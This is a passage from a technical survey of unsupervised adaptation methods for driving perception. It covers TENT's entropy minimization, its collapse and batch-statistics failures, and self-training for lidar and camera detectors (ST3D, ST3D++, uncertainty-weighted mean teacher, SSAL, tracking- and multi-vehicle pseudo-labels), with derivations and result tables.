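Self-training needs a collection of target images and time to go through them repeatedly, and a vehicle that drives into fog has neither. *TENT* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) therefore adapts the model while it makes predictions. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who developed Cal-SFDA.) TENT, short for "test entropy", changes the model slightly after every batch of inputs to make its predictions more confident. In *CAMA* (November 2026), Kang and Guo still called this objective, entropy minimization, the most common in test-time adaptation.

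TENT adapts using only the trained model and the unlabelled inputs it receives at test time. Wang and colleagues avoid source data because it may be private, distributing it with the model takes bandwidth, and a deployed system may lack the computing power to process it again. TENT leaves the original training unchanged, so it works with any differentiable model that outputs probabilities.

### Why low entropy was expected to mean low error

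Predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates on CIFAR-100-C, a set of small photographs in 100 classes with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. Stronger corruption also raised both the entropy and the loss. Wang and colleagues concluded from these results that reducing the entropy should also reduce the error.

That conclusion goes further than the observations, which describe a fixed model. Confidence may stop being a good sign of correctness once training directly increases it. Across 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, adaptation lowered both entropy and loss in most cases. But the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22, so the size of the drop in entropy was a poor guide to how much the model had improved.

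### What TENT changes in the network

TENT works through the normalization layers, which rescale a network's internal signals. In a network with batch normalization, each layer has many channels, and each channel responds to a particular visual feature. The layer transforms a channel's signal $x$ in two steps:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad x' = \gamma \bar{x} + \beta$$

A deployed network normally uses fixed normalization statistics, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, from the source data. In fog, image contrast drops and the signals shift, so the fixed values no longer match them. TENT recalculates the statistics from each incoming batch, which requires no training. Other researchers were testing this step by itself at the same time.

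To lower the entropy, TENT adjusts the learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters.

1. Discard the source statistics and freeze every parameter except the scales and shifts.
2. Run a batch of inputs through the network, calculating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from that batch at each normalization layer.
3. Output the predictions.
4. Average their entropy and take one gradient step on the scales and shifts to reduce it.
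5. Keep the new values and return to step 2 with the next batch.

Because the predictions come before the update, each batch benefits only from the updates made on earlier batches.

### The original results

| Experiment | Source model | New statistics only | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, error | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C, error | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
| GTA5-to-Cityscapes, mIoU | 28.8 | 31.4 | 35.8 |

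TENT lowered the error on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs in 1,000 classes, to 44.0%, a record at the time. Updating the normalization statistics alone gave 49.9%. That update accounted for most of the improvement on the CIFAR sets, while the entropy step contributed more on street scenes.

For the street-scene result, the model adapted to the target images before making its final predictions, so the test did not simulate a drive. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues adapted the model to one image with ten gradient steps and reached an mIoU of 36.4. These scores are now of historical interest, as they are well below the 75.5 that MIC reached with source data and a stronger network.

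The group also reported that TENT raised error from 71.3% to 79.8% when a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographed house numbers. TENT also brought no improvement on two datasets with natural rather than artificial shift, which other researchers had built by collecting new photographs with the procedures used for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### The gradient of the entropy

The effect of the entropy step on a single pixel follows from the derivative of the softmax, $\partial p_j / \partial z_k = p_j(\mathbf{1}[j=k] - p_k)$. Applying the chain rule to $H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$ gives

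$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -\sum_j (\log p_j + 1)\, p_j \,(\mathbf{1}[j=k] - p_k) = -p_k(\log p_k + 1) + p_k \sum_j p_j(\log p_j + 1)$$

The last sum equals $1 - H$, so

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k\,(\log p_k + H)$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient, by $p_k(\log p_k + H)$ times the step size. With three or more classes, the logit of the second most probable class can also rise if its probability is high enough. But Kang and Guo prove that the top logit rises the most, so its lead over every less probable class grows.

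For the sidewalk pixel with a road probability of 0.60, $H$ is 0.673 and $\log 0.60$ is −0.511. A step of size one raises the road logit by 0.60 × 0.162 = 0.097 and lowers the sidewalk logit by the same amount. The gap between them grows from 0.41 to 0.60, and the road probability rises to about 0.65, compared with 0.77 after one step on the hard pseudo-label "road".

The comparison changes at higher confidence. The table shows how far one step raises the road logit.

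| Probability of road | Entropy minimization | Hard pseudo-label "road" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Entropy minimization has no effect at a road probability of 0.50, where neither class leads. Its push toward the leading class is strongest at about 0.82 and fades as the probability approaches one. Above about 0.78, it is stronger than the push from a hard label. Entropy minimization therefore changes uncertain pixels less than hard labels do, but it does not keep confidence lower in the long run. After seven steps, the pixel's road probability is 0.946, against 0.938 with hard labels.

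In *Domain Alignment Meets Fully Test-Time Adaptation*, Thopalli, Turaga and Thiagarajan (2022) treat it as a drawback that the entropy gradient shrinks as confidence rises, because confident predictions then contribute little to training. They instead use a loss that raises the top logit equally strongly at any confidence. This may speed up learning, but it also removes the only feature of the entropy gradient that slows how quickly the model becomes confident in an error.

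As with hard pseudo-labels, the true class does not appear in the gradient. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) points out that, with two classes, swapping the probabilities leaves the entropy unchanged. A model that is 90% sure of road therefore gets the same loss as one that is 90% sure of sidewalk, and only the model's initial prediction determines which class the update favors.

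TENT cannot change one pixel's logits independently, because all the pixels share the same scales and shifts. It raises accuracy the same way self-training does, and only as long as correct predictions outweigh wrong ones.

### The trivial solution

A model that labels every pixel as road with full confidence has an average entropy of zero, the same as a perfect model. Researchers call this the trivial solution, and its loss is no higher than that of the correct solution.

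Kang and Guo show how a model can end up there. If every input in a batch has the same top class $k^*$, then the average probability of that class satisfies

$$\bar{p}_{k^*} \geq \exp(-\bar{H})$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy. Reducing $\bar{H}$ to 0.10 thus forces the class to take at least 90% of the total probability. The entropy step also keeps $k^*$ on top for each input, so the condition continues to hold.

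Kang and Guo tested seven vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions. Corrupting the images made the models' internal features for different images more alike, which biased the predictions towards a few classes. Entropy minimization then amplified this bias, and nearly all the models collapsed. Fog might have a similar effect on street scenes because it makes distant surfaces look alike, but the experiments did not include street scenes.

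Several things delay collapse in TENT. A batch with varied content pushes the shared parameters towards different classes, and these effects partly cancel. Small steps limit the damage from any one batch. The scales and shifts that TENT updates can adjust the network's existing features but cannot easily replace them. When Wang and colleagues updated all the parameters instead, the model never improved on the source model. None of this removes the trivial solution, so a long enough run of batches with little variety can still lead to it.

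In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) recorded a model collapsing under severe noise. Its predictions converged on a single class, and its gradients first grew sharply and then fell almost to zero. Entropy has almost no gradient when a prediction's probability is near one, so further entropy minimization cannot bring the model back.

A common countermeasure, used by Thopalli and colleagues, adds a second loss term that favors equal proportions of all classes in a batch. This suits benchmarks with balanced classes, but equal proportions would be the wrong target for street images.

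### Single images and consecutive frames

Small batches harm both parts of TENT, because the statistics become unreliable and fewer different inputs constrain the entropy step. *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) tested TENT on a stream of CIFAR-10-C images with mixed corruptions, where the source model had an error of 43.5%. TENT lowered the error to 39.8% with 200 images per batch, but raised it to 57.1% with 64 and to 90.0% with single images, the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet-C, *Bag of Tricks for Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) reported that TENT had an accuracy of 5.53% with two images per batch and 0.14% with one.

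Entropy minimization can work with fewer images at a time in segmentation because each image supplies many pixels for both the normalization statistics and the loss. In *Unsupervised Adaptation of Semantic Segmentation Models without Source Data* (2021), entropy minimization on individual Cityscapes images raised the mIoU of a model trained on GTA5 from 37.6 to 38.4 with one step per image and to 40.4 with five.

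Consecutive frames from a driving camera look alike, which adds another difficulty. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, explain why this distorts the batch statistics. Subtracting a batch's mean is meant to remove the effect of shared conditions, such as the greyness of fog, and leave the content that distinguishes the images. If one channel responds strongly to trucks and the car follows a truck for a whole batch, that channel's mean is high, and subtracting it removes much of the evidence of the truck. The entropy step also trains mostly on trucks in that batch, so it pushes the model toward predicting that class.

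Their measurements of classification error show how much the order of the images matters.

| Test images | Source model | New statistics only | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | 42.3% | 21.6% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10-C, images of a class arriving together | 42.3% | 73.4% | 76.4% |
| KITTI frames with artificial rain, in driving order | 12.3% | 35.4% | 39.6% |

The two CIFAR-10-C tests use the same kinds of corruption and differ only in how the classes are spread over time. This difference turned TENT's large gain in accuracy into a large drop. Most of the drop came from the new statistics, and the entropy step added three to four percentage points to it.

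### Networks with layer normalization

Transformers mostly use layer normalization, which calculates the mean and standard deviation from a single input's features. The result does not depend on the rest of the batch, and there are no stored source statistics to replace, so TENT only updates the scales and shifts by minimizing entropy. Group normalization, used in some convolutional networks, also works on one input at a time but calculates separate statistics for each group of channels.

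Niu and colleagues compared all three types on the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C, with one image per batch. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Network | Normalization | Source model | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Batch | 18.0% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Group | 30.6% | 21.5% |
| Vision transformer | Layer | 29.9% | 47.7% |

Layer normalization thus solves the problem of single images, but entropy minimization can still reach the trivial solution. The transformer's accuracy rose from 47.2% to 66.4% in fog but fell from 26.5% to 16.9% in frost. When the 15 corruptions were mixed, its average accuracy fell from 29.9% to 16.5%.

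Results on real street scenes are less favourable. In *From Question to Exploration*, Yi, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested SegFormer-B5, a transformer with some batch normalization, on ACDC images one at a time. They also tested the two parts of TENT separately. The scores are mIoU.

| Method | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 68.2 | 59.7 | 57.6 |
| New statistics only | 62.0 | 55.1 | 52.7 |
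| TENT | 63.3 | 57.6 | 54.9 |
| Entropy step with source statistics | 68.1 | 60.1 | 57.1 |

The new statistics caused the loss, and the entropy step recovered part of it. When the source statistics were kept, the entropy step made almost no difference. With batches of four images, TENT still performed worse than the source model. The group attributes the failure to how hard it is to estimate statistics for pixels, and it got better results by updating the transformer's attention layers instead. *Improving Batch Normalization with TTA for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving* (2024) found that TENT also lowered the accuracy of a driving detector.

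### When it helps, harms or does nothing

One argument for TENT is its speed. Niu and colleagues used it to adapt a ResNet-50 to 50,000 images in 110 seconds on one graphics processor, while a rival method that cleans each image with a generative model took about 40 hours. On ACDC, Yi and colleagues measured 2.0 minutes with TENT and 1.7 minutes without adaptation. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes the method as simple and light on computation, but notes that it assumes confident predictions are usually correct. Proponents can point out that this assumption often holds under a short, fixed shift, and that TENT then improves the model without labels.

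*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, August 2026) tested this case on CIFAR-10 test images with 15 corruption types at five severities, for a total of 75 conditions with 10,000 images each. TENT restarted from the source model in every condition and processed images in batches of 200. It raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 percentage points, while re-estimating the normalization statistics alone raised it by 12.2.

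| Corruption | Gain from new statistics only | Gain from TENT |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 25.9 | 28.0 |
| Blur | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Digital, such as compression | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Weather | 4.6 | 5.1 |

TENT helped most where the source model was weakest. At the lowest severity it raised average accuracy from 86.9% to 90.9%, and at the highest from 56.5% to 81.4%. In the hardest condition, severe impulse noise, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 67.0%.

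It lowered accuracy in 6 of the 75 conditions, by at most 1.1 points. All six were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus that the source model already handled with at least about 90% accuracy. New statistics alone also lowered accuracy in these conditions, but slightly less. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that sharpening predictions that are already mostly right brings little benefit and can overshoot. Adaptation may therefore slightly reduce a vehicle's accuracy in ordinary good driving conditions.

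Entropy minimization can also have almost no effect. The study included EATA, a variant of TENT that skips uncertain and repetitive inputs and keeps the parameters close to their original values. On average, its accuracy differed by only 0.09 points from the accuracy with new statistics alone. The filter apparently excluded so many images that the entropy step hardly changed the model.

On six of the corruptions, TENT's average accuracy rose from 83.8% with 32 images per batch to 85.1% with 128, then fell to 84.8% with 512. This may be because larger batches give better statistics but leave fewer gradient steps for the same number of images.

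These tests were easier for TENT than driving would be, because CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common and its images are not consecutive frames. Guha Majumdar and Saha also ran TENT through 256 batches of changing corruptions without a reset and saw no collapse, but a camera recording ten frames a second produces 256 frames in under half a minute. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) identifies error accumulation and the loss of source knowledge as the main risks over longer periods, and on Cityscapes-to-ACDC, TENT's accuracy declines as the weather conditions repeat.

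## Self-training for object detectors, from 2021

A pseudo-label for a pixel is just a class, but one for an object detector also includes a box. Lidar detectors describe a box with seven numbers: three for its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for its heading. Any of these can be wrong even if the class is right. A detector can also miss an object, leaving no box to use as a label.

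Lidar recordings vary a lot between datasets. *ST3D* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the nuScenes scanner has 32 laser beams and returns about 25,000 points per scene, while Waymo's has 64 beams and returns about 160,000. The group's follow-up, *ST3D++* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021), reports that the cars in Waymo, recorded in the United States, are on average about 0.9 m longer than those in KITTI, recorded in Germany. A detector trained on Waymo therefore tends to draw boxes that are too large for KITTI.

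The usual accuracy measure for detectors is average precision (AP). It is the precision averaged over different levels of recall (the share of real objects found), with all reported boxes ranked by score. A car's box normally counts as correct if its intersection over union ("overlap" for short) with the labelled box is at least 0.7. AP depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. A gain in AP therefore does not show whether calibration improved.

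### ST3D step by step

Yang and colleagues found that plain self-training on boxes with high class scores worked poorly for lidar detectors, so they changed every stage of the loop.

1. Train the source model on labelled scans, randomly resizing the objects in them.
2. Run the model on all the target scans and score each predicted box by its estimated overlap with the real object.
3. Accept high-scoring boxes as pseudo-labels, ignore those with middling scores and reject the rest.
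4. Merge the result with the pseudo-labels from earlier rounds.
5. Train on the pseudo-labelled target scans for two passes, distorting the scans more strongly as training goes on. Then return to step 2.

The resizing in step 1, called random object scaling, moves the lidar points inside each labelled box. If $p^l$, $p^w$ and $p^h$ are a point's coordinates along the box's length, width and height, the new position is

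$$p' = (r_l\,p^l,\; r_w\,p^w,\; r_h\,p^h)\,R^{\top} + c$$

where $R$ accounts for the heading, $c$ is the box's centre and the three factors $r$ are random numbers between 0.75 and 1.1. A 4.8 m car can thus become anything from 3.6 m to 5.3 m long. The detector has to work out each car's length from its points and can no longer rely on the average.

For step 2, ST3D adds a small network that predicts the overlap $u$ between a proposed box and the real object. Its loss is

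$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{iou}} = -\hat{u}\log u - (1-\hat{u})\log(1-u)$$

where $\hat{u}$ is the overlap with the labelled box. During self-training there are no labelled boxes, so $\hat{u}$ is the overlap with the pseudo-label.

Step 3 applies two thresholds to each box's predicted overlap. A box with a predicted overlap of 0.6 or more becomes a pseudo-label. If the value is between 0.25 and 0.6, the method leaves the region out of the training loss, so the detector isn't trained to treat it as either a car or background. If the value is below 0.25, the method deletes the box and treats the region as background.

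The memory in step 4 handles boxes that appear in some rounds but not others. It matches each stored box with the new box that overlaps it most and keeps the one with the higher score. Averaging them would give a wrong box if they pointed in different directions. The memory keeps a stored box the first time it has no match, moves it to the ignored group the second time and deletes it the third time.

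Step 5 addresses another weakness of pseudo-labels, that most mark easy objects. ST3D rotates and rescales the scans to make them harder, and multiplies the strength of these distortions by 1.2 at each of five points during training. Starting at full strength gave slightly worse results.

Yang and colleagues measured what each part of the method contributes when a detector trained on Waymo moves to KITTI. For this test, they replaced random object scaling with statistical normalization, an earlier method that resizes the source cars to match the average car size in the target region. This requires knowing that average, so the results are not fully label-free.

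| Training | AP for cars |
|---|---|
| Source model with resized cars | 59.2 |
| Plain self-training | 65.9 |
| + ignored group | 67.4 |
| + predicted overlap as the score | 70.6 |
| + memory | 72.5 |
| + increasing distortion | 73.4 |

The upper threshold matters most. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 lowered AP from 73.4 to 66.2, because too few labels remained. Removing the ignored group by setting both thresholds to 0.25 lowered AP to 68.0.

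### Results between datasets, and what ST3D++ changed

The next table gives the AP for cars without any information about target car sizes. Lyft is another American lidar dataset.

| Experiment | Source model | ST3D | ST3D++ | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo-to-KITTI | 27.5 | 61.8 | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| nuScenes-to-KITTI | 17.9 | 54.1 | 62.4 | 73.5 |
| Waymo-to-Lyft | 54.3 | 59.2 | 59.9 | 68.8 |
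| Waymo-to-nuScenes | 17.2 | 20.2 | 20.9 | 34.9 |

On Waymo-to-KITTI, ST3D closed three quarters of the gap between the source model and a detector trained on target labels, but on Waymo-to-nuScenes it closed only a sixth. Yang and colleagues explain that a detector trained on dense scans has low confidence where points are sparse, so it produces too few good pseudo-labels to learn from. The Lyft scores are probably too low for every method trained on Waymo, because Lyft's annotators left many cars at the sides of the road unlabelled, and detecting one counts as a false alarm.

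Once self-training begins, ST3D trains only on target scans, while ST3D++ also trains on the labelled source scans. Adding the source scans helped only when the detector kept separate normalization statistics for the two datasets. In a version that used target car sizes, adding them with shared statistics lowered the AP for cars from 73.4 to 68.1, while separate statistics raised it to 74.6. The AP for cyclists rose more, from 53.5 to 60.8.

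ST3D++ also covers pedestrians and cyclists. When adapting from Waymo to KITTI, it raised pedestrian AP from 43.1 to 53.9, above the 41.3 of a detector trained on KITTI's own labels. KITTI has 3,712 training scans, compared with Waymo's 158,081, so training on target labels does not always give the highest AP.

### A box that is confidently the wrong size

Suppose a car in KITTI is 3.9 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high, and a detector trained on Waymo without random scaling draws a box of 4.8 by 1.9 by 1.7 m around it. The real car fills 9.4 of the box's 15.5 cubic metres, so the overlap is 0.60. The detector has found the car, but the box counts as wrong because the overlap is below the usual threshold of 0.7.

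The network that predicts overlap was trained on Waymo, where a box of this size would fit a typical car. It might therefore predict an overlap of 0.80, which is enough for the box to become a pseudo-label. In the next round, the detector trains on its own box. The loss for the box's dimensions is already close to zero, so training does not move them towards the true size. The overlap between the prediction and the label, $\hat{u}$, is now close to one, so training also raises the predicted overlap. The scores are invented, but the example follows ST3D's rules.

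| Round | Length of new box | Predicted overlap | Box kept in memory | Its true overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 m | 0.80 | 4.8 m | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4.8 m | 0.88 | 4.8 m | 0.60 |
| 3 | 4.4 m | 0.84 | 4.8 m | 0.60 |
| 4 | 4.8 m | 0.90 | 4.8 m | 0.60 |

In round 3, the detector produces a better box, with a true overlap of 0.66, but the memory discards it because the old box has a higher score. The mechanism that protects good labels from random fluctuations therefore also preserves a bad one. The same self-reinforcement occurs in segmentation, except that here the class is correct throughout.

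The Waymo-to-KITTI measurements are consistent with this explanation. An overlap threshold of 0.5 mainly tests whether the detector finds the cars, while a threshold of 0.7 also tests how well the boxes fit them.

| Training | AP at overlap 0.5 | AP at overlap 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 89.9 | 27.5 |
| ST3D without random object scaling | 92.5 | 34.8 |
| Source model with random object scaling | 87.3 | 54.7 |
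| ST3D | 89.5 | 61.8 |
| ST3D with target car sizes | 92.4 | 73.4 |

The source model already found most of the cars. Self-training without random scaling made it slightly better at finding them, but most of the boxes still fit poorly. ST3D++ without random scaling did no better, with an AP of 33.7 at the stricter requirement, even though it also trains on correct labels from Waymo. Those labels match the sizes of Waymo's cars, so they don't correct the sizes of the boxes predicted for KITTI's cars.

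Most of the improvement thus came from a change made before adaptation started. The random scaling range of 0.75 to 1.1 also reflects a little knowledge of the target, since it shrinks cars more than it enlarges them. This suits a move from the United States to Germany, and the opposite move would probably need a different range.

### A missed object becomes a background label

Self-training for segmentation leaves out pixels below the confidence threshold. A detector, however, also trains on places without a box, because it has to learn where there are no objects. If it misses a car when labeling the training images, that location becomes an example of background.

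Suppose a detector gives each location a single score, and a distant car scores 0.20. If the car is labeled as background ($y = 0$), the gradient $p - y$ is 0.20, and a training step of size one lowers the score to 0.17. After four steps it is 0.12. The car is now less likely to become a pseudo-label in the next round, and similar distant cars also lose confidence. ST3D's ignored group prevents this for cars with middling scores, but not for cars that score below 0.25 or never receive a box.

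Detector ECE does not count missed objects, so a detector that gradually stops reporting distant cars could lower its ECE if its scores for those cars had been poorly calibrated.

### Class scores and box positions

Yang and colleagues found that the class score was only weakly related to how well a box fitted. Their data for *ST3D++* show the share of boxes that were correct at each class score and at each predicted overlap.

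| Score | Cars, class score | Cars, predicted overlap | Pedestrians, class score | Pedestrians, predicted overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.5 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | none |

These figures can be read like a reliability diagram. The class score for cars is close to calibrated, with about half of the boxes scoring 0.5 to 0.6 correct and 80% of those scoring 0.7 to 0.8. The predicted overlap is much too high at the lower end, where only 18% of boxes scoring 0.4 to 0.5 are correct. This is expected because it estimates how well a box fits and isn't meant as a probability of being correct.

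Predicted overlap still gave better pseudo-labels for cars than the class score did, raising ST3D's AP from 69.6 to 73.4 in the version with target car sizes. Choosing pseudo-labels only requires a score that separates good boxes from bad ones around the threshold, while a planner needs a score whose value is accurate.

Pedestrians are easily confused with poles and trees, so the class score is more useful for them. ST3D++ therefore combines the two scores in a weighted average, giving the class score a weight of up to 0.5. This table is the closest that either ST3D paper comes to measuring calibration, since neither reports an ECE.

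### Giving uncertain labels less weight

*Uncertainty-aware Mean Teacher for Source-free Unsupervised Domain Adaptive 3D Object Detection* (Hegde, Sindagi and colleagues, 2021) adapts a lidar detector in two stages without source data. The method is designed to handle wrong labels that score high enough to pass a threshold.

The first stage is ordinary self-training, with one difference: every round starts again from the source model's weights and takes over only the new pseudo-labels. The second stage uses a teacher and a student. The teacher processes each scan 15 times with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, so its outputs vary from one pass to the next. If the variance of these outputs for a region is $v$, the region's classification loss is multiplied by

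$$C = \min\!\left(1, \frac{1}{v}\right)$$

apart from a very small lower limit. A label with a variance of 4 thus counts a quarter as much as one with a variance of 1.

The table compares the teacher–student stage with and without this weighting. The scores are AP for cars of moderate difficulty. The rain is simulated.

| Experiment | Source model | Without weighting | With weighting | Trained on target labels |
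|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo-to-KITTI | 39.9 | 58.1 | 64.6 | 68.9 |
| nuScenes-to-KITTI | 17.3 | 42.0 | 47.9 | 68.9 |
| Waymo-to-KITTI in rain | 23.7 | 35.9 | 39.0 | 47.2 |
| Waymo-to-nuScenes | 15.3 | 17.1 | 21.1 | 32.7 |

The weighting helped in every experiment. But on nuScenes-to-KITTI, three rounds of the first stage alone reached 47.2, so the second stage added little to the score.

The method gives full weight to any label with a variance below 1, including a wrong one on which all 15 passes agree. Hegde and colleagues plotted the variance of the wrong labels and found many below 1 at the start of training and fewer at the end. The box that is too long for a German car would probably still get full weight, because every pass comes from a detector that learned from American cars. The weights also apply only to the classification loss, which does not affect the size of a box. The group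 reports no ECE.

### SSAL: measuring calibration during self-training

Munir, Khan and colleagues (2021) did measure ECE in a camera study, *Synergizing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (SSAL). They trained a detector on Sim10k, a set of 10,000 synthetic street images, and tested it on Cityscapes. Its ECE was 0.25, compared with 0.10 for a detector trained on Cityscapes labels. A box counted as correct if it had the right class and an overlap of at least 0.5.

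The method also relies on dropout. It runs the detector ten times on each image and groups boxes that have the same class and overlap by more than 0.5. A box becomes a pseudo-label if its group has an average confidence of at least 0.5 and appears in at least half of the passes. A box whose position varies widely between passes does not form a stable group, so this test accounts for position as well as class.

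SSAL also uses the rejected boxes. It crops a region around each one, about five times the size of the box, and uses these crops for adversarial training between source and target images. It computes the classification loss on target images only at the locations of accepted pseudo-labels, which limits the background problem because a missed car does not become an example of background.

| Method on Sim10k-to-Cityscapes | AP at overlap 0.5 | AP at overlap 0.75 |
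|---|---|---|
| Source model | 38.0 | 15.4 |
| Pseudo-labels chosen by confidence | 43.2 | 19.8 |
| Pseudo-labels chosen by agreement between passes | 49.5 | 26.9 |
| Agreement and adversarial training | 51.8 | 30.4 |

ECE fell during adaptation with pseudo-labels alone, fell more with adversarial training alone, and was lowest with both. Munir and colleagues show this only as curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to compare with other work. The result agrees with what Li and colleagues later found for segmentation. A limitation of both studies is that the labelled source images stayed in the training loss throughout. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from self-training, since adversarial training alone reduced ECE more.

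### Calibrated labels from a miscalibrated detector

Munir and colleagues also report that when they selected more certain boxes as pseudo-labels, ECE among the selected boxes dropped sharply. If a detector outputs 1,000 boxes and the selection accepts 400, the lower ECE applies only to those 400.

| Boxes | Number | Confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted as pseudo-labels | 400 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
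| Not accepted | 600 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The accepted boxes have an ECE of 0.02. Over all 1,000 boxes, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.188. A stricter selection could lower the ECE of the accepted boxes without any change to the detector.

Low ECE among the accepted boxes is useful for training because a high confidence score then usually comes with a correct label. But on the road, the tracker and planner receive every box above their own threshold, including many that the selection would have excluded. Applying the same selection there would require running the detector ten times per frame, which would multiply the computing time.

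### Labels from recorded drives

All these methods evaluate a box using the detector's own output for a single frame. A recorded drive provides more evidence, because a car that returns only a handful of lidar points at 70 m may be within 20 m a few seconds later, where it is much easier to detect. *Exploiting Playbacks in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for 3D Object Detection* (You, Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues, 2021) uses the later detections to label the earlier frames. The paper suggests that a private car could do this overnight while parked, without source data.

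Their method first links the detections into tracks with a Kalman filter, assuming that other vehicles keep a roughly constant speed and heading. It then goes backwards through the recording and corrects each estimate $x_k$ using the frames that came after it:

$$x_{k|N} = x_{k|k} + C_k\,(x_{k+1|N} - x_{k+1|k})$$

Here $x_{k|k}$ is the estimate for frame $k$ from frames up to $k$, $x_{k+1|k}$ is the filter's prediction for the next frame, and $x_{k+1|N}$ is the estimate for that next frame from the whole recording of $N$ frames. The matrix $C_k$ determines how much of the difference between the last two is used to correct the estimate for frame $k$.

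The method then gives each vehicle one size for its entire track, the average size of its three most confident detections. If the detector missed the vehicle in the middle of a track, the method fills the gap. It also extends tracks at both ends by predicting where the vehicle should be and running the detector again on a small area around that point. It stops extending a track after three misses in a row. It then trains the detector on all these boxes.

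The next table shows the AP for cars, at an overlap of 0.5, of a detector trained on the American dataset Argoverse and adapted to KITTI.

| Distance | Source model | Plain self-training | With tracking | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 m | 88.8 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 89.9 |
| 30–50 m | 65.2 | 68.5 | 72.4 | 79.9 |
| 50–80 m | 13.9 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 36.3 |

Tracking helped at longer distances but made no difference nearby, where the detector already found the cars. In an experiment by You and colleagues that adapted a detector from city and campus scenes to residential and road scenes within KITTI, plain self-training barely changed the AP at 50–80 m (30.9 to 31.2), while adding tracking raised it to 35.3. The adapted detector also did better than the offline tracker that produced its labels, which used the unadapted detector and had an AP of only 15.0 at 50–80 m on Argoverse-to-KITTI.

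Tracking can show that a car is present and where, but it corrects sizes only if the most confident detections have the right size. At an overlap of 0.7 and distances below 30 m, tracking raised AP from 47.8 to 54.7. Also using the average size of German cars raised AP to 73.5, close to the 78.0 of a detector trained on target labels. The three most confident boxes evidently tended to be too large as well. A false detection that persists over several frames can also start a track, which the method may then extend into further frames.

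### Labels from other vehicles

Vehicles that see the same street from other positions can also provide evidence for pseudo-labels. In *Learning from Distributed Eyes* (Ma, Tao and colleagues, September 2026), vehicles share internal features of their networks. The learning vehicle combines these with its own features to detect objects, then trains its single-vehicle detector on these detections.

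Radio bandwidth limits how much the vehicles can send. Each one therefore divides its surroundings into a grid and gives every cell a value between 0 and 1, based on its own detector's output. The benefit of receiving cell $(j,k)$ from vehicle $i$ is

$$[G_i]_{j,k} = \max\{[D_i]_{j,k} - [D_{\text{ego}}]_{j,k},\; 0\}$$

where $D_i$ holds the other vehicle's values and $D_{\text{ego}}$ the learner's. The learner requests the cells with the greatest benefit per unit of transmission time until the time runs out.

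The combined detections may include cars hidden from the learner's sensor, such as one behind a truck. Training on those would teach the learner to predict cars without evidence, so the method removes every box without a clear line of sight. It then trains on the most confident labels first and gradually adds the rest.

The table gives AP at an overlap of 0.5 on V2X-Sim, which is simulated, and DAIR-V2X, which contains real recordings. Ma and colleagues tested two starting models on each dataset, and the table shows the results for the weaker one.

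| Method | V2X-Sim | DAIR-V2X |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 49.1 | 41.2 |
| New normalization statistics only | 41.9 | 33.3 |
| Plain self-training | 45.8 | 35.3 |
| DOtA | 55.4 | 45.8 |
| Learning from Distributed Eyes | 55.2 | 49.1 |
| Trained on target labels | 81.8 | 65.8 |

Plain self-training made the detector worse on both datasets, including with the stronger starting model. Training on the labels from several vehicles improved the detector. DOtA, an earlier method that uses the positions and shapes connected vehicles report about themselves, did equally well in simulation but less well on real recordings.

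The formula for $G_i$ favours cells where another vehicle is confident and the learner is not, so it suits missed objects. But if the learner confidently detects a car where there is none, $D_{\text{ego}}$ is high, the benefit is zero and the learner requests nothing for that cell. The same applies to a real car with a confidently wrong box. The sharing scheme therefore does not target the errors that a detector's own scores fail to reveal, although features sent for neighbouring cells might still help.

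### Detectors that adapt on the road

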